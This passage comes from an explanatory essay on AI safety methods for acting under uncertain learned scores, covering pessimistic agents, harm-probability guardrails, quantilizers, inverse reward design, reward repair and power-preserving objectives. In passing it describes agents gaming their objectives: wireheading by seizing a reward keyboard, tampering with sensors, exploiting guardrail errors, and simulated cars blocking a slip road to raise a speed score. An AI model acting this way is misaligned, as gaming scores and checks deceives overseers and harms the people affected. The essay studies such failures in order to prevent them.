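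The mentor makes the design much more useful but weakens the guarantee, which doesn't cover the mentor's actions. Someone still has to be the first to try a new treatment, and the agent gives no protection if that person is wrong. The calculation is also impossible in practice for a rich collection of models, and the performance results apply only in the long run, with no estimate of how long that is.

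Pessimism may help against wireheading. Suppose people type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One model predicts that reward depends on how satisfied they are, and another that it depends only on the number typed. An ordinary learner might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models plausible would expect little reward from seizing it, because the first model predicts that people would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and say that such reassurance needs more rigorous support.

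### A limit on the probability of harm

A separate check can apply the same pessimism to the probability that an action will cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action when a cautious estimate of that probability is too high. The proposal is related to Dalrymple's verified policies, but it checks each action as it comes up.

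Bengio and colleagues compare the system to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is right. Suppose there are three theories, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.3 | 1% |
| Third | 0.1 | 40% |

The average predicted risk is about 4.4 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. If the third theory is right, the risk is nine times as high. A guardrail that uses the highest prediction blocks the action, but it would also block almost everything else if one of the theories always predicted a high risk.

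The proposed rule leaves out theories that are much less likely than their rivals. It goes through the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. In the example, the fractions for the three theories are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. With α at 0.2, the rule drops the third theory, estimates the harm at 1 per cent and allows the action. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three and blocks the action.

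If α is below δ times the probability initially given to the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never lower than the real chance of harm. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 0.01 and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0005. The guarantee holds at every moment and for every action, even if the data change over time. But it assumes that the true theory is on the list, and a designer who doesn't know which theory is true can only guess how small α must be.

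Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a small game with ten possible actions whose payoffs the player has to learn. A payoff above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected very few actions and the player died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rule balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

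Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a guardrail can fail if its limit is too high. One guardrail in the game used the true theory, and the player still often died when the limit was 10 per cent. A player who took a 10 per cent risk of death on each of the 25 moves in a full game would have a 93 per cent chance of dying before the end.

The rule could also help with faulty sensors. In one theory, "harm" might mean real harm, and in another, harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two theories. With α small enough, the guardrail keeps both, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm. This is a good answer to the vault problem in principle, but the system must start with the right concept of harm among its theories.

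Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to practical use. Nobody knows how to limit the overcaution, calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories, or turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something the system can assign a probability to. Because Bengio and colleagues plan to estimate the bound with neural networks, a capable agent might also learn to exploit errors in the guardrail, instead of errors in the score, by finding actions that the networks wrongly rate as safe.

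### Choosing from what people already do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that doesn't need a list of candidate scores or theories. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If its score counts only money, the system isn't penalized for causing a crash. Taylor's quantilizer instead starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades human professionals would make. It ranks these actions by the learned score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

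The rule limits harm because no action can become much more likely than it was in the trusted distribution. An action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely, and every other action becomes impossible. It follows that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted distribution) / *q*

If *q* is 0.01 and the professionals' actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, no matter how wrong the learned score is.

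The "near-perfect" score from the last section, which was right about every outcome except a disaster that it scored highest, shows how *q* affects the result. Suppose that the trusted distribution makes all 1,000 outcomes equally likely:

| *q* | Average true score | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 62.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 85.3 | 10% |
| 0.001 (maximiser) | 0 | 100% |

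Moderate selection raises the average a great deal, but it also makes the disaster exactly 1/*q* times as likely, because the score ranks it highest. The risk can therefore reach the bound, and a designer who wants to keep the probability of disaster below 1 per cent can't choose a *q* below 0.1.

A quantilizer is simple to approximate if *q* isn't too small. The designer can draw 100 actions from the trusted distribution and carry out the one with the highest score. This makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Cross and colleagues cite such designs as a way to limit optimisation instead of relying only on training before deployment.

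The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose one professional trader in 200 commits fraud, and the fraud is very profitable. With *q* at 0.01, up to half of the actions the quantilizer chooses from could be fraudulent. If the trusted distribution is a computer model of how professionals trade, the model may also be wrong about rare actions, and selecting for high scores may favor exactly those actions.

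Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If each choice carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk and the system makes 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. The risk can grow even faster when a disaster needs several steps. Suppose it needs three, and a person would take each one time in 1,000, so that people would cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. If all three steps fall in the top 1 per cent, the quantilizer takes each one time in ten and causes the disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often.

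The designer could apply the rule once to complete plans instead of to each step. The limit of 1/*q* would then hold for the whole plan. But this requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, and people's plans are much harder to model than their individual moves.

Critics also doubt that a quantilizer could be both safe and powerful. Selecting the top 1 per cent supplies less than 7 bits of information about which action to take, which is less than seven yes-or-no answers can supply. This may be enough to trade like an unusually good professional. But finding a plan that people would think of only once in a trillion attempts would require a *q* of about a trillionth, and the bound would then no longer rule anything out. The rule is therefore most useful for improving on things people already do fairly well and fairly safely.

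### Correcting the score

The rules so far leave the learned score as it is, but a designer can also treat it as provisional and ask people to correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2017 with inverse reward design, in which the system treats the designer's score as evidence about what the designer wants. The system assumes the designer chose a score that would lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind.

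"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a goal. The designer never thought about lava, so the written score contains no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the score literally would walk straight through lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that, because the training environment had no lava, the designer would have written the same score whether lava was worth 0 or −1,000. It therefore doesn't treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless.

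The inference leaves the robot uncertain about lava, so it still needs a cautious rule for choosing a route. If it averages over the possible scores and gives the −1,000 a probability of only 0.001, crossing lowers its expected score by 1, and it may cross to save a few steps. If it plans for the worst case, it goes round the lava, but it also avoids new kinds of ground that would have been good. The method also assumes that the written score worked well in training, so it can't help when the score fails in the situations it was written for.

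*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that starts with a faulty score and learns a correction to add to it. A system trains on the current score, and then someone compares examples of its behaviour with those of a reference system, which may simply copy existing practice. The method uses these comparisons to update the correction, then repeats the cycle.

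In one of their simulated tasks, a fleet of self-driving cars was meant to improve motorway traffic flow, but its score rewarded average speed. The cars learned to block the slip road so that nobody else could join. Suppose the score gives 12 to blocking the road and 10 to letting cars join, and people prefer the second. The correction could fix this by raising the 10 or lowering the 12. The method favours lowering the 12, because raising the 10 would risk rewarding everything else the reference system did, including its mistakes. It also discourages changes where the original score already ranked the behaviour correctly. When the researchers removed these safeguards, the correction did reward the reference system's other behaviour, mistakes included, and the results became much less stable.

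The other tasks involved pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a small grid world where the system could make tomatoes look watered when they weren't. By the end of training, the repaired scores had produced results at least as good as every rival method's in all four tasks, judged by the true score, and better than the reference system's. After only two rounds of correction, the method did better than all its rivals in every task except traffic, where it tied with a method that learns the score from scratch.

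These results are encouraging, but a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, and the averages come from only three training runs. In the insulin task, further training on the repaired score eventually made patients worse off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the system's behaviour stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference system. The proof assumes error-free comparisons that cover everything either system might do, which people couldn't provide for a complex task.

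Repair is less suited to catastrophes, because people can correct a fault only after the system has exploited it. In a simulator, a blocked slip road harms no one. In the real world, people could judge the planner's forecasts before it acts, but they might miss a harm, as with the distant genocide.

### Doing without scores on outcomes

Some researchers would avoid scoring outcomes altogether. Paul Christiano has proposed that a system take whichever action a person would rate most highly after careful thought. Designers could test the system's predictions of these ratings by asking people, but they have no comparable test for a procedure that infers someone's true desires from their behaviour.

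A critic objected that a plan that kills everyone is bad because of what it does, no matter who approved it. Christiano answered that people approve of plans whose consequences they like. This seems right, but it means that the reviewer has to judge the outcomes. The system can't use plans that the reviewer doesn't understand well enough to approve. If it searches a million proposals for the one with the highest rating, it will favour those that the reviewer overrates, perhaps because they are persuasive. It is much safer to have the reviewer consider only a few ordinary proposals, but then the system can't achieve much more than the reviewer could.

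Designers could instead give the system rules, or the standards of a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. A rule against giving drugs without consent doesn't require a score for every patient's future. But a system that follows the rule gives up good results that would require breaking it, such as saving an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. Someone who adds an exception for emergencies has to judge how bad an outcome must be to count as an emergency.

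Strict rules also forbid almost everything once they apply to risks. For example, a delivery van that must never risk injuring anyone can't leave the depot. If the designers allow a one-in-a-million chance of injury per trip, 10,000 trips carry about a 1 per cent chance of at least one injury. To decide whether this is acceptable, they have to compare the injuries with the benefits of the deliveries. Writing rules lets them make that comparison in advance and in public, which is an advantage over leaving it to a planner, but the rules may not fit situations nobody foresaw.

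A third approach is to protect people's ability to pursue their own aims. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a system that doesn't try to find out what anybody wants, since people's wishes change and their behaviour can't settle what they are. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried. In the version used here, her power is

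power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability of achieving the goal)²

Someone who can choose freely between two goals and achieve either one with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If there are four goals and the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of goals, then the person can give any goal at most a 0.5 chance. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, so the person has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more, so the system has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

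The system then combines everyone's power in a way that discourages inequality. Each person contributes −2^(−power), so two people with 1 bit each contribute a total of −1. If one of them loses her bit, her contribution alone falls to −1, and the total stays below −1 however much power the other gains. The system also assumes that people prepare for the worst it might do, except for what it has promised not to do. It can therefore increase their power by making promises, for example by labelling its buttons and doing what the labels say. The more an action increases people's power, the more often the system chooses it, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action.

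Heitzig and Potham conclude that such an aim might be safer than maximising a score for what people want. It would rule out many catastrophes, because people who are dead or enslaved can't achieve much. But the system would have no direct reason to bring about anything good that people haven't chosen. The system also needs a model of how people make decisions, which is hard to learn, and a world model good enough to predict what they could achieve.

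The measure of power is still a score on states of the world, and it can leave things out. Suppose a woman can choose between two careers and 1,000 colours of paint, and each combination counts as a separate goal. She can reach 2,000 goals, which gives her about 11 bits of power. If the system takes away her choice of career and offers her 2,000 colours of paint, her power stays the same. A designer could prevent this by describing careers in more detail than paint, but would first have to decide that careers matter more.
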